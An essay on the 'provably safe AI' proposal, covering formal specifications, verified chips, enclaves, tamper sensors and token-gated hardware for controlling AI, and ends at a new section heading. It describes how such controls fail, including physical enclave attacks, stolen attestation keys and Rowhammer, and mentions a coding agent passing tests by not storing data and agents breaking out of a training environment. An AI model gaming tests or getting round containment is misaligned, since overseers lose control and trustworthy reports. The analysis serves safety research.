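In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be turned into code grows with its intelligence. He pointed out that cats can't code, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. If so, a system close to superintelligence should be very good at exporting its knowledge as provable code.

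The first route, in which the model writes the code itself, has advanced much further than extracting programs from weights. AI agents have verified a small operating-system kernel, while the programs extracted from weights still do tasks like sorting lists and matching brackets. This progress makes the 2023 worry about timing less serious for ordinary software. It is weaker evidence for the conjecture, because a model that writes a sorting program may be drawing on textbooks rather than on how it sorts lists internally. The mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October are better evidence, because the model wrote down new results.

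Even so, these successes show that the amount of extractable knowledge is growing, while the conjecture is about the extractable share of what a network has learned. Larger networks also learn more things that are hard to write down, such as which of two jokes is funnier. It isn't clear how to count everything a network has learned. And if 90% of it became code, the part customers pay for might still be in the remaining 10%.

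### Whether provable replacements could compete

Omohundro's position in the 2024 discussion avoids much of this difficulty by requiring a proof only for what the AI produces, which may be a program, a simple network or a control policy (a rule that turns sensor readings into actions). Nobody has to understand or constrain the complex AI that produces it. If the AI can't supply a proof, it should not act in a dangerous setting. For example, an inscrutable network could plan a laboratory robot's movements, as long as a much simpler controller provably keeps the arm away from people.

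The critic thought this approach would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive" for every potentially dangerous use of AI, even after a massive effort to improve verification. That seems right for general-purpose assistants. An assistant that advises a chemist keeps producing new text, and whether its advice is dangerous depends on what the chemist does with it. A company that had to prove each answer safe would lose its customers to one that just ran the network. The objection is much weaker for a DNA synthesiser or a robot arm, which has a limited set of actions and can wait for a proof.

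This version of the proposal is more plausible because it doesn't depend on extracting everything a network has learned. But it is also much less ambitious, because the powerful network stays in use and the provable code only controls what the network can do in the world.

### Training on hardware that refuses unproven code

These networks must still be trained, but on chips meant to run only proven code. Peter McCluskey raised this problem in the 2023 LessWrong review and suggested proving that nothing can escape from the training run.

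Such a proof looks feasible for the simplest kind of training, in which a network only predicts the next word. The training program does the same kind of arithmetic whatever the weights are, so a proof could show that it reads only the training data and writes only to the file of weights. The proof is much harder when the model runs code and uses tools during training, because it must also cover those tools. The July breakout by OpenAI's agents shows that testing an environment with tools like these is not enough.

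The exemption would also have to continue after training. Michaud and colleagues and Huang and colleagues had to run their trained networks on many inputs to extract programs from them. Under the 2023 plan, networks would also keep writing code and proofs for as long as people wanted new software. So some GPUs would always have to run the most capable unproven networks, inside containment that those networks must not be able to break.

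McCluskey also thought that Tegmark and Omohundro had underestimated the burden on developers. If a network fails its safety proof, the obvious next step is to run it to find out why, but the hardware would prevent them from running it.

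## Writing the rules that are to be proved

Under the 2023 proposal, AI systems may write the programs and the proofs because a small checker will catch their mistakes. No program can catch a mistake in the rule itself in the same way, because the checker checks a proof against a formula, and only people know whether the formula matches what they wanted. For example, a sound checker will accept a valid proof that a plane will fly into any building its owner chooses.

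Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want people to write the specifications, with AI helping them to list every property they want. They also mention research on automatically translating ordinary language into logic. But if an AI system writes a rule as a formula too long for anyone to understand, people have to trust that system, which is what the proposal is meant to avoid.

### A rule for logging in

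Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. For a first attempt, let Opens(*u*, *t*) mean that the computer opens a session for user *u* at time *t*. Let Submits(*u*, *c*, *t*) mean that somebody submits the credential *c*, such as a password, for that user at that time. The rule is then:

For all *u* and *t*: Opens(*u*, *t*) ⇒ there is a *c* such that Submits(*u*, *c*, *t*) and Valid(*u*, *c*)

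A computer that never lets anyone in satisfies this rule, so the specification must also require that valid credentials open a session. An attacker can still break into a computer that meets the full specification.

If someone steals or guesses a password, the formula stays true, because somebody did submit a valid credential. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A launch computer with that code could satisfy the rule perfectly even if an intruder had guessed it.

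Attackers can also get around the rule by not logging in. Shellshock, a flaw in the widely used program bash, let attackers hide commands in text that a web server passed to bash, which then ran them. This opened no login session, so it didn't break the rule. Tegmark and Omohundro criticize flaws in bash in the sentence just before they call the specification easy.

A better rule would require every instruction the computer runs to come from a session that somebody opened with valid credentials. This excludes Shellshock, but it also forbids the web server, which starts when the machine does and belongs to no session. An exception for programs that the administrator installed would allow Shellshock again, because bash is one of them. The rule has to distinguish commands that the administrator chose from commands that a stranger supplied, which requires a much more detailed description of the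 system.

Rewriting the rules cannot stop a thief from using a stolen password, because the computer receives the same keystrokes from the thief as from the owner. A machine can only enforce rules about things it can detect. Physical keys make theft harder, but they do not remove this limit.

### Which rules people can already write

| Rule | What people have to define | How far they have got |
|---|---|---|
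| Memory safety | Which parts of memory a program may use | Standard definitions that suit nearly every program |
| Access control | Who may do what, and what counts as doing it | Good definitions for particular systems, such as seL4 |
| Collision avoidance | Positions, speeds, braking and reaction times | Formulas that work if the measurements are right |
| Do not help spread a virus | "Virus", "spread" and "help" | Lists of known dangerous organisms |
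| Do not harm humans | Harm, causation and what would otherwise have happened | Competing theories |

Omohundro would start with rules that almost all software should meet, such as no out-of-bounds memory access, no infinite loops and no exposure of private information. Most of these rules are easy to reuse, but a web server is supposed to loop forever, and somebody has to decide for each program which information is private.

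Collision avoidance is harder because a car can't guarantee that nothing will hit it, since another driver can run into it even while it is parked. The rule therefore has to concern the car's own behaviour, such as always leaving enough room to stop if the car in front brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. The car behind reacts after one second and slows by 6 metres per second every second, so it needs 30 + 30²/(2 × 6) = 105 metres to stop. If the car in front can slow by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 30²/(2 × 8), or about 56 metres, so the gap must be at least 49 metres. On an icy road the car behind would slow less quickly than the rule assumes, so it could keep this gap and still crash.

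Concepts that people learn from examples are even harder to define. The LessWrong commenter who doubted that anyone could define "virus" suggested trying the simpler task of writing a formula that takes the colours in a picture and gives the probability that it shows a dog. The best anyone can do is train a neural network on pictures of dogs and use whatever it computes as the formula. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows specifications to contain neural networks in this way. A proof might then show that a machine never makes anything the network rates as dangerous, but an attacker could still misuse the machine by finding something dangerous that the network rates as safe.

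A rule against harming humans needs definitions of harm and causation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* cites several theories of each but says that neither is easy to formalise. A natural approach is to compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened, but someone has to choose which alternative to use. For example, a patient may be better off after an operation than with no treatment, but worse off than with a more careful surgeon.

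Wei Dai, a cryptographer, gives a more troubling example. Suppose a man lives in an impregnable fortress, and an AI system talks him into adopting its goals with an argument that is wrong but extremely convincing. The system has not broken in or damaged anything. To count this as harm, a rule would have to define what his goals were and which ways of changing them are legitimate.

### The DNA synthesiser

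A DNA synthesiser builds a molecule from a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. One possible rule is that it must never make a molecule containing a sequence on a forbidden list. This rule is simple to write as a formula, and a short program can check each order against it.

The rule is also easy to evade. DNA encodes proteins using three letters for each building block, and each building block has about three spellings on average. A protein with 100 building blocks therefore has roughly 3^100, or 5 × 10^47, spellings. The rule can ban the protein itself instead of particular spellings, but attackers can change the protein too. In 2025 Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign dozens of dangerous proteins, and many of the new versions got past DNA companies' screening software. Even after an update, the software missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

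Tegmark and Omohundro ask for something much broader. In their bioterrorism scenario, design software releases only designs that are "provably safe for humans", and synthesisers don't operate without a proof of safety. In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson objected that this is far beyond present-day biology. A sequence could cause harm by encoding a new virus or by being inserted into a human cell. Dickson argued that the only precise way to predict what a new virus would do is to simulate it inside a complete human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. Simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells in a human body for a year would take about 10^18 times as much computing, even if human cells were equally simple and never interacted.

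A commenter replied that Dickson had attacked the wrong proposal, because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of synthesisers that provably can't make "certain pathogens". But Dickson's objection does apply to the proposal as published, which includes the broader rule as well as this narrower one. The broader rule is in the 2023 paper, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* itself suggests limiting how harmful the molecules found by automated medical research may be. The same paper also concedes that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells that people have to measure.

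But Dickson overstates how much a guarantee requires. A synthesiser that makes only sequences from an approved list can't make a new virus, and proving that it keeps to the list requires no simulation. However, biologists often need sequences that nobody has made before. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, challenged readers to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking Kevin Esvelt's research. Esvelt is an MIT biologist who works on altering the genes of wild populations and on preventing engineered pandemics.

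No rule about sequences alone can meet this challenge. Vaccine developers sometimes need parts of dangerous viruses, and a terrorist could use the same parts. The rule has to depend on who is ordering and why, perhaps by requiring a signed permit from a biosafety committee. Such a rule is easy to write, but it has the same weakness as the login rule, because anyone who steals a permit or gets one by fraud satisfies it.

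### How cryptographers got their definitions wrong

Cryptographers have been trying to define security formally for decades. According to Dai, who once found a weakness in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, they often proved a system secure and later discovered that the proof, or its definition of security, was wrong. Dai expects that defining safety for advanced AI will be much harder and that there won't be decades to correct mistakes.

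*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, describes an early "provably secure" system. In Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme, the sender squares a message and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number *n*, whose factors are the secret key. Rabin proved that decrypting messages was as hard as finding those factors. His proof covers only attackers who see encrypted messages but can't get the owner's machine to decrypt messages for them.

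Suppose *n* is 77. The attacker squares 10 to get 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, and has the machine decrypt 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the machine returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. The attacker now has the key, even though Rabin's proof is valid.

Other definitions required too little secrecy. Cryptographers had devised a way to play poker remotely with encrypted cards, and Lipton (2010), in *breaking provably secure systems*, recalls writing a paper on how to cheat at it. The encryption hid the cards but preserved one mathematical property of the number representing each card, so a player could often tell which half of the deck an opponent's card came from. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who told Lipton that the paper had influenced them, later defined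 *semantic security*, which requires that seeing an encrypted message give an attacker practically no help in working out anything about the original.

After Dai's discovery, cryptographers published repairs to SSH in 2002, with proofs that the repaired versions were secure. A few years later, others found an attack on one of those versions. The attacker sends a message in small pieces and counts how many the receiver waits for, which reveals part of the hidden text. In the 2002 proof, the cryptographers had assumed that messages always arrive whole. By 2010 researchers had a definition of security that covered this attack, and a proof that another version of SSH met that definition.

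The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes concluded from failures of this kind that proofs often have limited relevance to cryptography. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Goldreich called this "utterly wrong". Goldreich has a good case, since an explicit definition gives critics something to attack and repair, and the definitions did improve. But they improved because attackers exposed the mistakes, and a mistake in a rule for a biohazard laboratory might kill people before anyone could correct it. MIRI also thinks that "friendliness" is much harder to specify than security, because it involves a lot of philosophy.

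### Mistakes in the specifications of programs

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three distributed systems that their developers had proved correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the systems to networks and disks, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no bugs in the protocols, which the proofs did cover.

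About a quarter of the sampled specifications in the vericoding benchmark were weak or badly translated, even though Bursuc and colleagues had used a language model to compare translations with the originals. Some of the weak specifications were written by people who left out part of what their own English descriptions required. The share is probably lower in the full benchmark, because the sample includes only tasks that a model had solved, and weak specifications are easier to satisfy.

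Weak specifications can look reasonable. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes an essential requirement for compression software: compressing a file and then decompressing it must return the original. A program that copies files without shrinking them meets this requirement. Lorica also describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests.

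Specifications also need upkeep. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that many, perhaps most, changes to ordinary software also change its specification, so programmers can introduce a new mistake with each feature.

### Whether AI can translate what people mean

Most of the evidence on AI translation comes from mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% also satisfied two AI judges that compared their meaning with the original. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 translations the judges rejected were wrong, so nearly a quarter of the statements had become valid Lean with the wrong meaning.

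With Lean's error messages, the model produced more successful translations but also made many more of these mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the messages and no other tools, the number of well-formed translations rose from 54 to 203. The number that satisfied the judges rose from 45 to 127, and the number that were well formed but failed the judges rose from 9 to 76. The model kept making changes until Lean reported no errors, but Lean doesn't check whether a translation preserves the original meaning.

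In one example, the textbook states that any nonempty set of matrices (grids of numbers) closed under multiplication and inverses contains the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. The textbook assumes that all the matrices in the set have inverses, but Lean's library gives every matrix an "inverse", using zero when there is no real one. A set that contains only the zero matrix then meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity matrix, so the translated statement is false. One human reviewer and one AI judge gave the translation 10 out of 10, which is worrying for a plan that relies on people to catch mistakes in specifications.

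Newer models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had one attempt at each statement and no tools, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of the translations from each. Zhang and colleagues had two newer models review the 54 rejections, and only four turned out to be translation errors. Most of the others were mistakes by the judge. However, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training. Textbook statements also have a much more settled meaning than a laboratory rule that requires "appropriate training".

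A translation of a proof can differ from the original without anyone noticing. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement with a wrong proof and asked for that proof in Lean. The model returned a correct proof instead. They also found differences between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and the accompanying Lean code. One estimate requires four extra derivatives in the paper and five in Lean.

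These differences don't affect the main theorem, and Tegmark and Omohundro's plan works with any valid proof of the right statement. But they show that it is risky to rely on an AI system's English explanation of a rule, since the formula may not match it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguity in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like other worst-case results, this matters less in practice, because people can often ask the writer what a sentence means.

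One useful precaution is to instruct the AI to leave a hard proof unfinished rather than weaken the statement, as in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026). *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) describes a test that changes one number in a problem and checks whether the Lean version changes to match. People could test a safety rule the same way, by changing a distance or a time limit. NASA has a tool that avoids free translation. Engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English, and the tool uses fixed rules to turn each sentence into logic.

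### Whether coarse rules are enough

Omohundro thinks that working out the right rules should be one of humanity's main activities over the next decade, and doesn't claim that formal methods can discover them. But he believes that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that the first ones can be digital versions of existing rules.

Coarse rules make sense when a machine has a limited set of actions and people can tolerate false alarms. A synthesiser that makes only approved sequences needs no definition of harm, and neither does a data centre that shuts down every month unless officials renew its permission. These rules would delay some research and leave some computers idle, which may be acceptable for the most dangerous equipment. Coarse rules are much less useful for AI systems that talk to people. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead when shown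 out of context, and no simple rule would stop this without also blocking honest uses of the photograph.

Existing rules are a sensible place to start, but machines can check only some of their requirements. US guidance for laboratories that handle dangerous germs calls for self-closing doors and air that flows inwards, both of which sensors can monitor. It also calls for risk assessments and appropriate training, which require judgement.

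The rules also rely on most people trying to comply. A safety officer can stop laboratory staff who follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, but a proof checker will let them carry on. Before relying on a digital rule, people should therefore have capable AI systems search for disastrous actions that it permits. Such loopholes may be hard to find, but people can often recognise one when shown it. Omohundro has proposed a similar adversarial process that keeps generating and refining specifications. If the search finds nothing, though, the rule has only passed a test, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves insist that passing tests is not enough.

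## Provably compliant hardware

Even a perfect safety rule gives no protection if the computer can also run software that violates it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want processors that run only programs with a valid proof of compliance. Nobody sells such a processor yet, but recent phones contain many of the parts it would need.

### From the factory key to the signed report

Suppose a data centre buys an AI chip of this kind. It would work as follows.

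1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a private key in the chip and certifies the matching public key. It also fixes in the chip the public key of whoever may approve its start-up software.
2. When the chip powers up, it runs a short program that nobody can change. This program checks the signature on the next piece of start-up software, which checks the piece after it, and so on until the operating system is running. Engineers call this *secure boot*.
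3. An AI company submits a program with a proof, and the operating system checks the proof in the way that Necula and Lee described.
4. If the proof is valid, the chip loads the program into memory that no other program can alter, and runs it. It treats everything else in memory as data and refuses to execute it.
5. An outside inspector sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs a statement containing that number and a *hash* of its start-up software, the specification and the program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This step is *attestation*, and the random number stops the owner from sending an old statement again.

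| Step | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Key fixed at manufacture | Common in phones and server processors | Proof that nobody kept a copy of the key |
| Secure boot | Common in phones, consoles and servers | Start-up software with a proof of correctness |
| Proof check | Checkers that run as ordinary programs | A chip that demands a proof |
| Running only approved code | Phones and consoles that demand a signature | The same for AI chips, with proofs |
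| Attestation | Server chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia | Protection against an owner with tools |

Tegmark and Omohundro point to Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) as early versions of the hardware their proposal needs. An enclave is a protected area that keeps keys and data secret from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Apple puts one in all of its products, including its watch.

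The missing chip would probably need little new circuitry. A manufacturer could approve only one operating system, which contains a proof checker and starts only programs that come with a proof. This depends on signature checks, which sometimes fail. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check updates to their microcode, the chip's internal instructions. An attacker could use the flaw to load malicious microcode.

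A chip that runs only proven code might restrict AI much less than it seems to. A program that multiplies large tables of numbers can carry a valid proof of memory safety and still run any language model, including the leaked one in the bioterrorism story, because the chip treats the model's weights as data and requires no proof about them. Claude's verified Python interpreter likewise runs harmful scripts as correctly as harmless ones. To stop the leaked model, the specification has to cover the weights too. Nobody can yet prove much about the weights of a large model, so the chip would probably check them against a list of approved hashes instead. That check is useful, but it only shows that somebody approved the model.

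### How engineers verify a chip's logic

All of this assumes that the processor carries out its instructions correctly. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium sometimes divided incorrectly. It calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, because a table in its division circuit had missing entries. By one estimate only one random division in nine billion came out wrong, but Intel eventually recalled the chip. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), who work at Intel, date the company's focus on formally verifying arithmetic to this bug.

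Testing every case is infeasible. Double-precision division has two 64-bit inputs, so there are 2^128 possible pairs. At a billion tests per second, testing them all would take about 10^22 years.

Intel's main alternative is *symbolic simulation*, which runs the circuit on letters instead of numbers. For example, a circuit might add two bits, *a* and *b*. Its carry is 1 only if both bits are 1, so it is *ab*. Its other output is 1 only if exactly one bit is 1, so it is *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. The carry counts double, so the two outputs together represent 2*ab* + (*a* + *b* − 2*ab*), which equals *a* + *b*. This algebra covers all four possible inputs. Checking a 64-bit adder this way takes much more algebra, but still doesn't require listing the inputs.

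Division and multiplication are harder, and engineers usually split them into stages. In 2023 a team using this approach verified double-precision division in 7.5 hours of computing, which is long for one operation but only has to be done once per design. According to *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*, the chip designer Arm and its partner Mentor Graphics have proved multiplication and division correct in both single and double precision, though their list of finished proofs includes square roots only in single precision.

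Automatic solvers tend to get stuck on large multipliers. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) therefore uses solvers to exhaustively check the operations they can handle, and structured Lean proofs for the rest. AI is also starting to help. *Formal that "Floats" High* (2025) describes the stage-by-stage verification of a floating-point adder and compares handwritten properties with AI-generated ones.

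The most ambitious published case is from Intel. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes how a team replaced most testing with proof for the part of the processor that does the calculations. That part has more than 2,700 kinds of internal instruction, and the work took about 20 person-years, roughly as much as seL4.

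Three bugs still reached the manufactured chips, the fewest for any major part of the processor. One got through because the specification didn't define when a certain signal should occur. Another was in logic that the team hadn't finished verifying. The third occurred because the protocol for communicating with the memory unit was wrong, even though the circuit followed it correctly.

Symbolic simulation works well on circuits that take numbers in at one end and deliver results at the other, but poorly when many parts feed signals back to each other, because the number of possible combinations grows too quickly. People then have to write invariants by hand, as they once did for software. This is probably why nobody verifies a whole chip by symbolic simulation.

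So engineers simulate the full chip to see whether it misbehaves. For the Core i7, this simulation ran at 2 to 3 steps per second, while the finished chip runs at 2.66 billion. A single simulation would need around 35 years to cover one second of the chip's work. Kaivola and colleagues write that all the simulation done on a large server farm before manufacture covers no more than a few minutes of the chip's real running time.

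Industry-wide results are getting worse. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents who work on custom chips said that their first manufactured version was good enough to go into production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens EDA also found that verification already takes about half of project time and that most projects run late. Most of these failures are unrelated to security, but they show that ordinary chips are far from carrying a proof.

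AI may change this quickly, as it has for software. One supporter of provable safety argued in a 2024 forum discussion that a chip's designers must already have an argument in their heads for why it works, so an AI system should be able to write it out formally. This is plausible for logic errors, but a proof about the logic doesn't cover firmware, power or timing, which respondents to the Siemens survey also blamed for failed chips.

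### Failures below the logic

A lock might be proved to open if and only if someone enters the right eight-letter password. There are 26^8, or about 209 billion, possible passwords. But if the lock checks the letters one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, a guess with more correct letters at the start takes slightly longer to fail. Someone who can measure the difference can find the password one letter at a time, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses. The proof is still valid, because it covers which passwords open the lock but not how long the lock takes to reject the others.

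Real chips leak information through timing, power use and radio emissions. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, two ways to read secrets from processors that worked mostly as their designers intended. Bar Kama and Kaivola responded by adapting Intel's symbolic simulation to look for leaks. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* reports that this method revealed previously unknown potential leaks in the calculation unit, even though Intel had been formally verifying such units for two decades. Their work shows that proofs can cover some leaks once somebody adds them to the specification. Covering leaks through power use would require a model of the chip's electrical behavior as well as its logic.

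Proofs about software, including those for seL4 and xv6, assume that a stored bit keeps its value until a program changes it. But in most memory chips, heavy use of one row of cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows, a problem called Rowhammer. Attackers have used it to steal cryptographic keys and break the isolation between programs, and the problem gets worse as manufacturers pack cells more tightly. Omohundro has suggested modelling the physics of the memory chip, working out which patterns of use are dangerous, and then translating software into versions that provably avoid them. Nobody has yet done this for a commercial memory chip.

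Someone at the factory can also add a component that isn't in the design. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a research attack from 2016 in which a single hidden capacitor eventually opened a back door in a processor. Proofs about the published design would still be true, but they wouldn't apply to the altered chip.

### What it costs to break an enclave

Enclaves are supposed to keep data private and computations correct even on a machine that the user doesn't control, according to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*. They are the closest available products to the hardware in the 2023 proposal. Intel, AMD and Nvidia now offer them for whole servers and GPUs.

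Researchers keep breaking trusted execution environments. Unmitigated Risk lists successful attacks on Intel's or AMD's versions in each year from 2023 to 2025. One of the 2024 attacks, HyperTheft, extracted the weights of AI models.

The worst attack for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan is TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed in October 2025. An attacker needs physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers say a hobbyist could buy all the equipment second-hand. They extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with those keys can also defeat Nvidia's protection for GPUs and run AI workloads without it. Weeks earlier, largely the same group had published another physical attack, WireTap, and a different team had published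 Battering RAM, which needs about $50 of equipment.

Anyone who steals an attestation key can sign a statement that approved software is running on a genuine, untampered chip, regardless of what is actually running. Inspectors who rely on attestation would see nothing wrong until someone discovered the theft and revoked the key.

AMD does not plan to fix the problem. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are outside the scope of its enclave technology. This exclusion is defensible for cloud computing, where customers mainly fear hackers and guards keep strangers away from the servers. But under the 2023 plan, the chip must also enforce rules against its owner, who employs the guards. AMD never promised protection against such an attacker, so no patch can fix the mismatch.

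Security experts still think the approach is worth pursuing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the most important work in AI security, with help from more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. Enclaves for AI systems came fourth, a tamper-proof module for storing model weights eighth, and formal verification of security properties ninth. The paper lists the module as something still to "design and build".

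### Tamper sensors and zeroisation

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest detecting physical attacks by surrounding important hardware with sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. If a reading goes outside its permitted range, the device warns the rest of the network and erases its keys (*zeroisation*) so that the attacker cannot obtain them. It can then no longer sign attestations, so other machines stop trusting it. A biohazard laboratory could similarly destroy dangerous material when someone breaks in.

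Banks already keep their most important keys in sealed modules that work this way. An AI chip is much harder to seal because it gives off about as much heat as a small electric heater, needs constant cooling, and sits in a server that technicians sometimes have to open.

False alarms are another problem. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and each has a false alarm once a century, about three chips a day will erase their keys, and somebody trustworthy will have to inspect each one and give it a new key. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would also make tampering harder to detect. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that a saboteur could shut down a data centre by setting off the alarms.

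An attacker may try to fool the sensors instead. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend using several sensors whose readings must agree, since it is harder to fake a consistent combination of camera image, vibration and temperature change. They would ultimately like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. No such proof exists for any device, and ordinary tamper-resistant products rely on testing by people who try to break them.

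### Whether this chip is the one in the proof

Even if a processor's design has a complete proof, an inspector at a foreign data centre cannot confirm through attestation alone that the chips there follow that design. Attestation shows that each chip holds a key that the manufacturer certified, but it does not verify the circuits around that key.

Part of the gap is easy to close. Engineers write a chip's design in a language similar to a programming language, and software turns it into a plan of gates and wires. Kaivola and colleagues mention that Intel uses formal tools to confirm that its circuit diagrams match the original description. After manufacture, no tool can compare a mathematical object with a piece of silicon, so somebody has to look at the chip.

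Inspecting a chip closely enough to find tampering generally means destroying it layer by layer, so inspectors can only take samples. If a factory has doctored 1% of a batch of 10,000 chips, a random sample of 300 will include at least one doctored chip about 95% of the time. If it has doctored only the one chip that will guard a missile, the same sample has a 3% chance of including it. Even in a chip they examine, inspectors can easily miss a change as small as one extra capacitor among billions of components.

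The hardware engineer Andrew Huang has shown how to photograph a chip's circuits through its back with infrared light, without damaging the chip. But silicon is transparent only to light with a wavelength of about 1,000 nanometres or more, which is many times the size of the transistors in a modern AI chip. The method could therefore reveal a large added circuit but not a small one.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose "design for transparency", which means laying out chips so that the available sensors are guaranteed to reveal changes above a certain size. Designers might have to give up some speed for this, for example by using larger transistors in the part of the chip that checks proofs. That seems a good trade, because the checker is small and doesn't need to be fast.

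They also want provably protected factories. These have the same problem as Thompson's doctored compiler, since the factory's machines contain chips from an earlier factory, which someone may have compromised. Buying the checking hardware from rival countries would help. If a program could run only after chips from manufacturers in two rival countries had accepted its proof, an attacker would have to corrupt both supply chains.

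### AI that expires, stays in one place or runs on tokens

Several of the uses Tegmark and Omohundro suggest for compliant hardware need no proof about the AI system's behaviour, so they could arrive much sooner than a chip that requires such proofs.

The simplest example is an AI program with an expiry date, called "mortal AI". The hardware won't run the program after that date. The chip needs a clock that its owner can't turn back and that keeps running when someone unplugs the machine, or it could get a signed statement of the time from a trusted server.

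"Geofenced AI" runs only in permitted places. Tegmark and Omohundro would build a satellite-navigation receiver into the hardware, but satellite signals are weak, don't reach far into buildings, and are fairly easy to fake. More recent proposals instead measure how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the server sends the chip a random number and gets a signed answer within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 300 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip look further away by delaying the answer, but can't make it look closer without extracting the chip's signing key and having another computer answer in its place.

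In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software of this kind, which estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The software is optional for customers and relies on the chip's enclave features, which TEE.fail defeated. It only reports the location, while the 2023 proposal would disable a chip that is in the wrong place.

The most powerful idea in this group is a chip that needs a steady supply of digital tokens. Tegmark and Omohundro credit it to Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who described several versions in 2022. In one, the computing cores regularly request signed approval from a separate controller for a certain number of further calculations, and they slow down or stop without it. In another, the manufacturer builds a fixed set of single-use codes into each chip. This version is simpler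 and harder to attack, but it limits the total amount of work the chip can ever do.

A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would share them among its chips. If each token lets one chip run for an hour, a project with 10,000 chips would use 240,000 tokens a day, and the regulator could see from its requests how much computing it is doing. Aguirre noted that a project might ask for more tokens than it needs and save the rest for secret work.

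Tokens that expire prevent this kind of hoarding and also give the issuer an off switch. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to the way biologists breed dangerous bacteria to depend on a rare chemical, so that any that escape soon die. The expiry time is hard to choose. If tokens last a month, an out-of-control AI system may keep running for weeks after the regulator stops issuing them. Hour-long tokens would stop it within the hour, but a failure of the regulator's computers lasting more than an hour would also stop every approved system.

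In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed a related design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It would put a small "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would monitor the chip's activity and enforce rules such as a limit on the computing used for training. The design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it, and they could agree on new rules later without replacing the hardware.

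This approach requires much less formal verification than the 2023 proposal, because the AI chip can run unproven programs and only the guarantee processor and its short rules need to be proved correct. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the processor can count calculations more easily than it can identify their purpose. The approach also depends as heavily as the 2023 proposal on an enclosure that resists tampering by the chip's owner.

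David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that building off switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. He is right that a single issuing key would be an extremely attractive target, since a thief could use it to license any project and a saboteur could stop all of them. Dividing the power to issue tokens would reduce this risk. If a chip needed approval from any three of five independent issuers, an attacker would have to steal three keys to license a secret project, or disable three issuers to switch everything off.

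## Provable contracts that decide which actions may happen

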